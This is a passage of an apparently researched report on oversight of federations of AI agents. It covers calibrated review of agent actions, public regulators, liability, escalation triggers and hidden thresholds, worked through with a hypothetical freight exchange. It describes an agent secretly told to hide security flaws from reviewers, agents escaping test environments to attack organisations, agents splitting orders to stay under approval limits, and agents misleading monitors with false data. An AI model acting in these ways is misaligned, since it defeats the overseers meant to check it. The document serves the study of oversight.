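There are no measured results yet. Ruan and Zhang planned 40 simulations with 200 agents each and published their predictions in advance. Halfway through each run, they plan to add 15 hostile agents, five of them voting as a bloc, and remove 20 reputable ones. So far they report only a pilot with five agents and simulated contracts, which showed that the experiment was feasible. In the full experiment, software with fixed rules will stand in for the human adjudicators, so it will not test how well people do that job.

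### Penalties in proportion to concern

A vote turns each reviewer's judgement into yes or no, so mild unease counts the same as alarm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that uses the strength of each judgement. In Calibrated Collective Oversight, one agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One option must be a safe fallback, such as leaving things as they are. Reviewers, which can be weaker models, then score every option, and the system adds up how far each reviewer's score for an action differs from its score for the fallback:

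$$\Delta(a) = \sum_{i} |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|.$$

Here $q_i$ is the score from reviewer $i$ and $a_0$ is the fallback. If $U(a)$ is the action's usefulness, the system picks the action with the highest value of

$$U(a) - \lambda\,\Delta(a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the level of caution. Suppose an agent on the freight exchange considers three options for payments, and five reviewers rate their concern from 0 to 1. They all give the current provider 0.1. Their concern rises slightly for a small trial of the new provider and a great deal for a full switch.

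| Option | Usefulness | Penalty $\Delta$ | Result at $\lambda = 0.1$ | Result at $\lambda = 0.4$ | Result at $\lambda = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current provider | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Small trial | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Full switch | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.50 |

The system makes the full switch when caution is low, runs the trial when caution is moderate, and keeps the current provider when caution is high.

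Nobody has to guess the right level of caution, because the system adjusts it after each decision:

$$\lambda_{\text{next}} = \lambda + \eta(\ell - \alpha).$$

The loss $\ell$ is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that the members will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to undo the caution added by one harmful action, which steers the system towards one harmful action in 20.

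Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming tasks. For each task, an agent wrote three patches with low, medium and high effort. In about half of the tasks, the researchers secretly told the agent to hide a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten reviewers, all copies of a weaker model, saw each patch and four randomly chosen files. The low-effort patch was the fallback.

| Rule | Chosen patches with a hidden flaw | Tasks solved |
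|---|---|---|
| Always choose low effort | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always choose high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets but lost much of the stronger agent's ability. It is also unclear how much the reviewers contributed. Without them, a rule that chose the high-effort patch for a random one in 11 tasks and the low-effort patch for the rest would also have accepted flaws about 5% of the time. It would have solved about 13.5% of the tasks, less than one percentage point below the reviewed system's rate. Much of the control seems to have come from learning after each task whether the chosen patch was flawed.

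The method did better in a text-based adventure game in which players can lie, steal or hurt others to get ahead. Without oversight, the agent committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5%. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the agent scored about as well as it did without oversight. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2%, slightly above the target, and the score fell by about a quarter.

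Both tests had a single agent under review and reviewers with no stake in the result, whereas competing companies might exaggerate their concern. In the payment example, at $\lambda = 0.4$, one reviewer could block the trial by raising its score from 0.2 to 1. The formula penalises any difference from the fallback, so a reviewer that considers the trial safer than the current provider also adds to the penalty.

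Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average loss after $n$ decisions, even if an adversary chooses the situations:

$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar{\lambda} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}.$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the starting level of caution and $\bar{\lambda}$ is the level at which the system always picks the fallback. The proof assumes that the fallback never causes harm and that the system learns the true result of each action. Delays and random errors in that feedback weaken the guarantee only gradually. With $\lambda_0 = 0$, $\bar{\lambda} = 1$ and the settings above, the limit is about 5.4% after 1,000 decisions but 48% after ten. The exchange makes thousands of bookings a week but might change its payment provider only once in several years. For such a rare decision the guarantee is almost useless, and Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to extremely rare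 catastrophes.

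## The case for independent overseers and public authorities

Suppose a proposed routing rule would send 200 more trucks a day through a small town near the southern port. It would save the freight exchange's members $9,000 a day in fuel and waiting time, and cost the town's residents $14,000 a day in delays, noise and road repairs. All five companies' agents vote for it. Each has done its task correctly, which was to judge whether the rule serves its owner.

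Extra reviewers or a stricter voting rule would not help the town, because they reduce errors and the problem is a conflict of interest. Supporters of independent oversight conclude that members cannot be trusted to judge decisions whose harms fall on outsiders. They want bodies that the federation does not control to have the power to inspect, investigate and halt it.

The members could offer the town a seat on their panel, but the town would have one vote against five, and the companies could later withdraw the seat. A body is independent only if the members cannot pick its staff, cut its budget or decide what it sees. METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI voluntarily gave it access, on terms that left out the company's safeguards, but a federation with something to hide could refuse that access.

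### Several bodies with certified staff

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose giving several independent bodies the authority to monitor markets of agents, investigate incidents and intervene. The overseers could be certified professionals with training, tools and clear routes for escalating a case. Certified software could help them handle the volume of work. The proposal also calls for protecting overseers from manipulation and overload.

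Tomašev and colleagues do not specify the details. On the freight exchange, an escalation route might begin when software detects that truck traffic through the town has tripled. An analyst then has one hour to find the cause. If the cause is a new routing rule, the case goes to an investigator who can demand the members' records, and only two senior officials acting together can suspend the rule. Each step needs a deadline, or a case could stall while the trucks keep running.

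Several bodies can look for different harms. A transport regulator would notice the traffic, while a competition authority would be more likely to notice that freight prices had stopped falling. But each might assume another is dealing with a problem, as the programmers did in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of agents, so one body should take the lead on each incident.

### The powers to inspect, investigate and halt

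Inspection happens before anyone knows of a problem, investigation determines what caused a harm, and a halt stops activity that may be causing harm. Each requires different information from the members.

| Power | What the overseer has to find out | What the members have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Whether the exchange is working within its limits | A register of agents and their owners, the current rules, booking totals across all members, and access for tests |
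| Investigate | What caused a harm and who could have prevented it | Dated logs of instructions, messages and tool use, and of the data each agent saw |
| Halt | What to stop, and what would be dangerous to interrupt | A live list of agents and their helpers, working stop and restart controls, and a list of urgent shipments |

An investigator also has to know that nobody has rewritten the logs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a ledger in which each entry contains a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the entry before it. If a company alters Monday's record, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so anyone who checks can see the change. The link between an agent and its named owner would also extend to any agents that agent creates, so a company could not avoid blame by acting through them.

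An investigation can take weeks, but a decision to halt a system has to rely on information that is already available. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewers will need real-time access to logs, test results and system documentation, and possibly the authority to suspend a system.

Companies may object that their agents' instructions contain trade secrets. This objection is weaker against a public authority than against a panel of competitors, because the law can bind officials to secrecy. Inspectors could also do much of their work with booking totals, and ask for private instructions only when investigating a specific harm. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for lawsuits over AI that government agencies use. The supplier would disclose confidential details to the court, and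 where appropriate to the challengers' experts, under an order restricting who else may see them.

### Liability and insurance for collective acts

An outsider harmed by many agents together may be unable to show which one was at fault. Nobody can sue or prosecute the agents themselves either, because AI systems have no legal personality, according to statements by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cites these statements.

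Tomašev and colleagues look to corporate law for a solution. Someone injured by a company's product can claim compensation from the company without finding the employee who made the error. A comparable rule would let the town claim from the exchange as a whole and leave the five companies to divide the cost, perhaps by freight volume. The town would be paid, but the responsibility gap would remain because the rule would not identify an agent that could have prevented the harm. The rule would also give each member a reason to watch the others, though careful companies would have to help pay for harm caused by careless ones.

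Insurance can make members pay for the risk to outsiders before any harm occurs. Suppose the exchange has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 million of damage to outsiders. The expected loss is $20,000, and an insurer that adds 50% for its costs and profit charges $30,000. If a cap on bookings per carrier lowers the chance to 0.4%, the premium falls to $12,000. The cap then saves members $18,000 a year in premiums, which gives them a reason to adopt it even if they care nothing about outsiders. Tomašev and colleagues would also let insurers refuse cover to agents without adequate controls, which would keep those agents out of the market.

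Insurers would have to estimate these probabilities with almost no record of past losses. They would also face claims from many federations at once if a popular model developed a fault.

Liability can also discourage members from looking for problems. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm that monitors thoroughly produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors little can plead ignorance. Making the exchange liable whether or not it knew of the danger would remove much of the advantage of monitoring little.

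### Central review and supervision across firms

An outside body cannot examine every booking, so it needs a way to decide what to look at. One model is the US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, which reviews significant regulations before federal agencies issue them. Caputo proposes a similar central review of the most important AI systems in government, either by OIRA or by a new unit in the budget office.

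Under this proposal, a system would be more likely to get central review if it affected many people, made or strongly influenced high-stakes decisions, or was used in a sensitive field such as immigration or public benefits. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact, so a reviewer who examined only those would see about one use in eight.

An agency would keep a file, which Caputo calls a Model and System Dossier, for each system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The file would record the system's role, data, test results, known weaknesses, monitoring plan and change history, as well as the officials responsible. An update that materially changed the system's results or the reasons behind them would require a new notice and an explanation. Smaller updates would only go into the change log.

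On the freight exchange, central review would suit a new routing rule or payment provider, as in cases (a) and (b). The members would submit a dossier covering the effects on carriers and nearby towns, and the reviewer could demand changes before the decision took effect. Central review would not suit case (c), which involves no proposal.

Mills recommends an approach that starts from combined data instead. Many financial firms rely on the same few AI models and cloud services. If an update changes how a common model behaves, each firm may notice only a shift too slight to prompt action, even though the total harm is large. Mills therefore recommends that the FCA build AI tools to monitor outcomes across firms in near real time. The tools could compare prices and complaints, search trading data for signs of market abuse, and identify firms that depend on the same supplier.

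The tools would flag unusual patterns for human supervisors, who would decide whether to intervene. The tools could draft requests for information or propose action, but Mills would not let them act on their own, even with people watching. Firms would have to supply timely data in a common format, and small firms might need simpler systems and more time. Mills also warns that closer monitoring could discourage reasonable risk-taking unless the FCA sets its tolerances carefully.

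With this kind of supervision, an official could see that hundreds of agents from all five companies had switched to one carrier. But the official might not see this until the bookings were final, so the exchange would still need circuit breakers. Both models are still proposals. Caputo's would require changes to administrative law, and the FCA's board and executives have to decide whether to adopt Mills's recommendations.

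### The European Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission already has some of these powers over general-purpose AI models, which include the language models behind most agents. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the companies that provide these models. According to an August 2026 article in The Next Web, it can evaluate a model, restrict the model's access to the EU market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

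The first major test involves OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke out of test environments in the summer and attacked other organisations. In October the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This supports the argument that an overseer needs the power to demand records.

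Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

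These powers apply to a federation only indirectly. Suppose the exchange's members use models from three developers. The Commission can question each developer and evaluate each model, but none of the developers runs the exchange or sees all the bookings. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A provider can meet these duties and its model can still contribute to a harmful rush when hundreds of agents run on it and the other two models.

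In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find this weakness throughout the Act. It regulates individual models and systems, and assumes that lawmakers can divide responsibility clearly among those who build and use them. Most of its duties on AI systems apply only to high-risk uses, which probably exclude booking trucks. Enforcement is also split between national authorities and the AI Office. The Commission could act against a developer that had broken the rules and whose model had helped cause a rush, but its powers over general-purpose models do not appear to let it order five freight companies to pause their exchange or hand over their combined booking data. Other laws, such as competition law, might allow this in particular cases.

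### Slow procedures and scarce expertise

Public bodies can take years over decisions that agents make in seconds. Caputo describes a recent revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, and officials had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page introduction to the rule.

Supporters of independent oversight can reply that an overseer can make some decisions faster than others. It could suspend the routing rule for a day on limited evidence, then take several weeks to decide whether to restore it. In case (c), where even an hour is too long, it could approve the circuit breaker's limits in advance and check afterwards whether they worked.

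Lack of expertise is harder to remedy. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing agents requires deep technical knowledge and costly institutions, which governments struggle to provide. Reed and colleagues suspect that only the staff of major AI providers have the expertise to analyse some system-wide risks, and suggest that regulators might require those companies to do the analysis. Microsoft, a large AI provider, funded their research. Relying on the companies' analysis would bring back the conflict of interest that outside oversight is meant to avoid, unless officials could at least test the conclusions.

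Tomašev and colleagues mention another option, in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to check compliance with public safety goals. This could attract specialists a government cannot afford to employ. But an auditor that the federation chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the authority should assign the auditor and set the fee. Costs could fall over time, because one thorough test of a model can inform decisions about every federation that uses it.

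### Federations that cross borders

Suppose two of the exchange's members are in the Netherlands, two in Britain and one in Singapore. If a Dutch authority halts the agents of the two Dutch companies, the other three can continue and take the trucks those two release. The halt may then punish two members without stopping the harm. The exchange could also move its servers to a country with weaker rules.

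An authority can still regulate business that reaches its territory. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers providers that place models on the EU market, even if the providers are based elsewhere, and systems whose output people use in the EU. But if every country does this, one supplier may face conflicting rules. Reed and colleagues add that a foreign supplier's government may object, and that British regulators should proceed cautiously when the supplier's country has no similar rules.

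The more practical reply is to prepare for joint action. Mills recommends that UK authorities consider a common plan for AI incidents that affect many firms. The plan would set out when to escalate a case, who does what and how the authorities communicate. They would rehearse it with foreign counterparts where relevant. Regulators in several countries told Mills that they were willing to cooperate on cross-border incidents. But their national priorities differ, and agreeing on who may halt another country's companies is much harder than rehearsing a response.

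### Capture by people or by agents

A body that can halt the exchange is valuable to anyone who can control it. The largest member might offer the body's officials well-paid jobs, or a government might use it to favour domestic carriers. Agents could also influence it by flooding its staff with alarms or feeding false data to its monitoring software. Tomašev and colleagues warn that whoever captures the central infrastructure could disable its safeguards, bypass them or turn them into weapons. They regard this as a basic tension, since effective enforcement needs some of the centralisation that creates the danger.

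One reply is to divide the power to halt among three bodies and require any two to agree. A single captured body could then neither order a halt alone nor block one that the other two want. Waiting for a second body takes time, so each could also have the right to order a one-hour pause alone. A captured body could still cause an hour's disruption, and the members would have to decide whether the extra speed is worth that risk.

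Dividing power helps little if all three bodies depend on the same data or the same AI tools, because one deception could then mislead them all. The danger is greater if those tools run on the same model as the agents they monitor. Caputo also warns that government agencies can become dependent on AI suppliers, and recommends contracts that let agencies audit the supplier's system and move their data elsewhere. For core public functions, a government might need to develop its own system.

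A large member can dominate the federation's own panel, so capture is a risk even without an outside body. An outside body would be an improvement if it were harder to capture than that panel. It would need to publish its reasons, accept court review and let its halts expire unless someone renews them. Capturing it would still do more damage, because it would have greater reach.

### Who pays for a mistaken halt

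Suppose an overseer stops all bookings for a day because a data error made ordinary trade look like an attack. The members lose $60,000 and the carriers lose $25,000 in cancelled trips. Unless a contract, an insurance policy or a law shifts these losses, each business bears its own. The carriers did nothing wrong, and independent oversight is supposed to protect outsiders like them.

An overseer that had to pay for every mistaken halt could become too timid, because it would gain nothing from the harm it prevented and would be safest never acting. One that never had to pay might halt activity too readily. As a compromise, the members could pay into a fund that compensates everyone who loses from an honest mistake, and the overseer could be liable only for bad faith or serious carelessness. Tomašev and colleagues propose an insurance pool for harm that agents cause together, which the members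 could extend to mistaken halts. They also call for safe ways to resume activity after an unwarranted halt, but do not say who should pay for the interruption.

General law on public bodies gives partial answers that vary by jurisdiction. Under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU must compensate for damage its institutions cause. Its courts generally require a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects the claimant, so an honest error may not be enough. In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 shields the FCA from most claims for damages unless it acted in bad faith or violated human rights. Lawmakers wrote neither rule with halts of AI agents in mind, and under both the businesses could easily have to bear the loss.

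If the overseer is a private body, its contract with the members can set who pays and cap the amount. The cap would not normally bind the carriers, because they did not sign the contract.

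## Which decisions should trigger extra review

A mistaken halt costs money, but a harmful decision that nobody examines can do more damage. Human approvers, reviewing agents and public authorities can examine only a small share of what agents do, and a circuit breaker responds only to what it measures. They all therefore depend on triggers, which are rules or measurements that send a decision to extra review or set off a halt. Relying on triggers assumes that somebody can write a rule that identifies the important decisions before they cause harm.

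### What a trigger can check in a single action

Irreversibility is an obvious trigger, because a later review is of little use if nobody can undo the damage. But it can be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the party responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A booking on the freight exchange fails the last condition as soon as the carrier turns away another customer.

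Restoring an earlier state can also do new damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored files and databases, they sometimes erased someone else's newer work. Similarly, if the exchange restored last week's routing rules to remove one bad edit, it could delete a correction the fruit importer made yesterday.

Some designs grade irreversibility instead of treating it as yes or no. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which is about insuring losses from agents, assigns a score of 0 to reading data, 0.2 to a database entry that can be rolled back, 0.8 to an email to an outsider, 0.9 to a completed payment and 1 to a permanent deletion. Organisations are meant to adjust these defaults to their own backups and procedures. *CASEL* (2026) sends an action to a person only if it is irreversible and its estimated consequence reaches a set level, so reviewers don't have to approve every routine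 email.

Somebody still has to label the actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that blocks any call with no acceptable way to reverse it, but people must write its tables by hand for each new set of tools. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI assistance. One of them then rated 148 of these, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. Some of the disagreement was about what should count, such as whether an outsider might have noticed a change. The exchange's members would have to settle such questions in their agreement.

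The number of members who depend on whatever an action changes is a better guide to its system-wide impact than a spending limit. A spending limit is easier to apply, but it covers only what the owner pays. Rewriting the routing rule costs the furniture company nothing, so a spending limit would not trigger a review. The exchange can count the dependent members from its records of who uses the routing service, although those records would not show the effect on a town near the port.

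An agent's confidence can also serve as a trigger. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is correct, $c_r$ the cost of a review and $c_w$ the cost of a mistake. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows that review is cheaper on average when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_w}.$$

If a review costs $5 and a mistake costs $100, the agent should ask for review whenever its chance of being right is below 95%. If a mistake costs $120,000, the threshold rises to 99.996%. Agents can rarely justify that much certainty about a complex decision, so under this rule nearly all decisions with system-wide impact need review, however confident the agent is. Confidence is more useful for sorting small decisions, provided the agent estimates it well. An agent that overstates its chances by four percentage points will treat a 92% chance of being right as 96% and skip the review. If a mistake costs $100, the expected cost of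 going ahead is $8, compared with $5 for a review.

One possible trigger for extra review is novelty, which doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular danger. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychological research in which people reason more deliberately about decisions that are consequential, novel or in tension with a norm, and proposes a similar pause for agents before consequential actions. The exchange could flag any type of action that has not appeared in its logs for 90 days. But this rule would flag almost everything in the exchange's first months, and it would miss a harmful practice that had become routine. The paper also warns that a language model may judge the same case differently on different runs, which is a reason to have fixed software do the flagging where possible.

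Changes to the federation's own rules and safeguards are the easiest to catch. They pass through a few known places, such as the settings of the routing service, so software can stop all of them without estimating anything. They also deserve review because they can disable the other triggers. Suppose an exchange with 400 agents pauses bookings when 150 of them switch to one carrier. An agent that raised this limit to 1,500 would prevent the pause from ever triggering. Gradual changes can have a similar effect. A limit of 150 that rises by 1% a week reaches about 252 after a year, so the software should compare each new version with the last one a person reviewed.

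### The published escalation rule

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, combines three of these triggers. An agent should escalate a decision to a person if

$$p_{\text{success}} < \tau \quad \text{or} \quad \text{action} \in A_{\text{irreversible}} \quad \text{or} \quad \text{cost} > B.$$

Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the estimated chance of success, $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable chance, $A_{\text{irreversible}}$ is a list of irreversible actions and $B$ is the amount the agent may spend without asking. Any one of the conditions is enough to require escalation. Roitman also recommends escalation when a task is outside the agent's scope or sets off a safety rule.

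Suppose the freight exchange sets $\tau$ at 0.9 and $B$ at $5,000. Owners can cancel a booking for 20 minutes, so the software treats bookings as reversible. The rule then gives these results for the three cases:

| Action | Estimated chance of success | On the irreversible list? | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One agent rewrites the routing rule | 0.97 | No | $0 | Passes |
| (b) The members adopt a new payment provider | 0.95 | No | $40,000 | Escalates |
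| (c) One of 300 agents books the same carrier | 0.98 | No | $900 | Passes |

The rule stops only the payment decision, which the members were going to vote on anyway. It misses case (a) because the edit is cheap and the exchange can restore the old wording in seconds. Adding a trigger for changes to common rules would catch it.

Case (c) has no such fix. The 300 bookings cost $270,000, which is 54 times the spending limit, but the rule applies to each $900 booking separately, so they all pass. Adding bookings to the irreversible list would not help, because the rule would then stop every booking, even on ordinary days.

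Triggers can improve when they take account of earlier actions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed records of agents at work, including 29 runs in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A simple rule that separated reading from writing flagged 18 of those actions. A second rule also flagged any call that could send data out after the agent had read data, unless the recipient was on an approved list. It flagged all 29 and added only nine stops to the 1,895 that the simple rule produced in harmless runs. It caught the other 11 only because it treated visits to web pages as a way for data to leak. But this rule tracks only one agent's history, so it would miss case (c).

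### Triggers for collective action

Suppose 50 agents share the cold storage at the southern port, and a trigger flags any agent that takes more than 5% of the space. Each agent takes 2%. None of them comes near the limit, yet together they take

$$50 \times 2\% = 100\%.$$

Once the store is full, it has no room for the next load of fruit. Limiting each agent to 5% of the space prevents overbooking only if at most 20 agents use the store. To keep a fifth of the space free with 50 agents, the limit would have to be 1.6% each. On a day when only ten agents needed storage, they could then use just 16% of the space.

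A trigger on the total works better. If it is set to fire above 80%, the 41st agent's booking sets it off while 18% of the space is still free. The exchange could also add up the shares by owner. If each of the five companies runs ten of the agents, a 5% limit per company would trigger review at a company's third booking. This stops a company from avoiding the limit by splitting its orders among its agents, but it would fail if each of the 50 agents had a different owner.

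The members also have to decide where to look for concentration. In the cold storage example, the agents' shares are equal, so a search for one dominant user would find nothing. In case (c), no agent books an unusual amount either, but the carrier's share of all bookings changes.

Correlated moves are another possible sign. Reid and colleagues suggest watching for synchronised price changes, bids that reinforce one another and correlated shifts in supply or demand among supposedly independent participants. It is hard to decide how much correlation is normal. Suppose each of the 400 agents has a 2% chance of switching to a particular carrier in any ten minutes. If they act independently, eight will switch on average, and 20 or more will do so about once a month. But real agents see the same storms and price cuts, so surges of 20 could be common and harmless. The members should therefore base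 the limit on past trading rather than a formula that assumes independence.

Rapid growth can reveal a problem before the total looks alarming. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) suggests tracking how fast existing agents create new ones. If an agent and all its helpers each start two new helpers every hour, there are three agents after one hour, nine after two and 243 after five. A limit of 100 agents would not be reached until the fifth hour, but a trigger based on growth rate could fire in the second or third. That trigger would also fire when a member added agents for a busy season. Tracking growth in messages might have exposed the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face, since their traffic had overloaded the package store before the attack.

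Triggers are hardest to write for abilities that appear only in a group. Tomašev and colleagues describe four agents producing a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends and a fourth combines the results. On the freight exchange, one agent might know each port's inspection record, another might predict delays and a third might book routes. Together they could learn to steer goods away from inspections.

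Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, sudden jumps in the groups' success, and clusters of agents that repeatedly work closely together. A jump would be more worrying if the group were also gathering resources. But agents can be copied, deleted or replaced by helpers, which makes a stable group hard to identify, and an ability may grow too gradually to cross any limit at a clear moment. These proposals are untested. Measuring only bookings and prices on an exchange would not reveal the new ability.

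### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best direct measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents running on its models and used Claude to classify them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high.

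Humans were also involved less often in harder work, in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest ones. The riskiest groups of actions tended to involve security, financial transactions and medical information, although Anthropic suspects that many of them were tests.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 public tools. From download figures for a subset of them, Stein estimated that the share of use involving tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because an agent may call a downloaded tool thousands of times or not at all.

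The two studies are compatible because most changes are reversible. An agent can edit a file 50 times and restore it after each edit. Neither figure transfers easily to a federation. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, where saved versions make recovery easy. A freight agent, by contrast, spends much of its time making commitments to other companies. Anthropic also judged each call in isolation, so it could not see whether many harmless calls added up to a harmful result. No public study seems to have measured how often agents' actions have system-wide impact.

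### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose the freight exchange grows to 100,000 actions a day, of which 20 have system-wide impact. A trigger catches 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day it produces

$$20 \times 0.95 = 19 \text{ true alarms} \quad \text{and} \quad 99{,}980 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ false ones}.$$

Reviewing the alarms at five minutes each takes about 85 hours a day, the work of 11 people on eight-hour shifts. Only one alarm in 54 is real, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that even a low error rate among them produces most of the alarms. This is called the base-rate problem. Halving the false alarm rate would save about 42 hours of review a day, while detecting every harmful action would add only one true alarm.

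Even a false alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the rule that took account of earlier actions required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or for about 22% of the agents' calls. At that rate, the exchange would have to review nearly 22,000 actions a day. A narrower rule that stopped only severe actions cut the stops in harmless runs to 1,087, but it flagged only nine of the 29 harmful actions. These rules targeted actions that are hard to undo or could leak data, not those with system-wide impact, but the members would face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed actions.

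A second filter can remove many false alarms before a person sees them. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then automatically approves those on a low-risk list, and sends only the rest to a person. On the exchange, the second filter could clear flagged actions that change no common rule and add little to any shared total. The table shows two such filters, both of which keep 95% of the true alarms.

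| Method | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Hours of review | System-wide actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trigger alone | 19 | 1,000 | 85 | 1 |
| With a filter that removes half of the false alarms | 18 | 500 | 43 | 2 |
| With a filter that removes 90% of the false alarms | 18 | 100 | 10 | 2 |

The better filter saves 75 hours a day but misses about one more system-wide action. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, the saving is about $4,500, so the filter is worthwhile only if the extra missed action would do less than $4,500 of harm on average. A single rush to one carrier could easily cost more. The members could avoid much of this loss by sending some alarms, such as those for changes to common rules, straight to a person. The filter also needs information that the first trigger lacks, because if both rely on the same estimate of risk, the filter will tend to repeat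 the trigger's mistakes.

It is hard to check whether a trigger catches 95% of the important actions. Of the actions the first trigger doesn't flag, only about one in 99,000 has system-wide impact. If the members audited 100 unflagged actions at random each day, they would find an important one about once every three years. They would learn more by planting realistic test cases, such as a disguised change to the routing rule, and counting how many the trigger catches, although they could test only for dangers they had thought of.

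Another approach is to set the limit for review by how much time reviewers have. *LEASH* (2026), which hands difficult computer tasks from a weaker agent to a stronger one, sets its limits so that a chosen share of tasks goes to the stronger agent. With ten hours of review a day, the exchange could examine 120 actions, so it would flag the 0.12% with the highest risk scores. The limit has to apply to the same unit that reviewers examine, such as a single step or a whole task. If software flags 1% of steps and the flags are independent, about 18% of 20-step tasks will contain at least one flag. A fixed share keeps the workload predictable, but the number of dangerous actions can change from day to day. On a day with 200 dangerous actions, at least 80 would get no review.

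### Should the thresholds be secret?

Agents can learn to stay just below a limit they know. If purchases above $5,000 need approval, an agent can divide a $12,000 order into three orders of $4,000. An agent that tries to finish quickly may do this without being told to, because it discovers that smaller orders avoid a delay. Applying the limit to the total of related orders closes this gap, but the agent may find another.

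Tomašev and colleagues recommend hiding the trigger conditions and changing them over time, so that agents, like a company facing a financial audit, do not know exactly what will be checked. They also recommend withholding details of the monitoring system from the agents. Reid and colleagues say that participants should not know the conditions that set off circuit breakers on shared resources.

The members have good reasons to object to a secret limit. A fruit importer with a busy harvest season needs to know whether its normal orders could stop the exchange. If it loses a shipment because of a halt, it needs to know what the limit was to argue that it was unreasonable or unfairly applied. Members also cannot meaningfully consent to a rule they have not seen. And whoever sets a secret limit could adjust it to favour one company without the others noticing.

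The limits may not stay secret, either. If the five companies negotiate them, all five know the numbers and can pass them to their agents. An independent body could set the limits instead, but an agent can still discover a fixed limit by trying orders of different sizes and noting which ones cause a delay.

The case for keeping a trigger secret is strongest when it only starts a review. A review is a small burden on an honest member, and knowing the trigger in advance mostly helps members who want to avoid review. Limits that carry penalties should be public, because it is unfair to punish a company for breaking a limit it could not have known. Quotas on a shared resource have to be public for that reason too, and because agents cannot stay within a quota they do not know.

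Halts are harder to classify, since they can impose large losses on members who did nothing wrong. As a compromise, the exchange could publish what it measures and the range of possible limits, but not the exact limit for the day. Suppose it draws a whole number from 101 to 150 each morning and pauses bookings when that many agents have switched to one carrier. Members would know that 100 switches never cause a pause. A group of agents that stopped at 149 switches, which would be safe under a known limit of 150, would cause a pause 98% of the time. To keep the risk at 10%, it would have to stop at 105. After a pause, the exchange could publish that day's number so that members could check that it had followed its own rule and challenge the range if it was too low. However, some harmless surges between 101 and 149 would stop trade on one day and not on another.

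## How well human and AI reviewers perform

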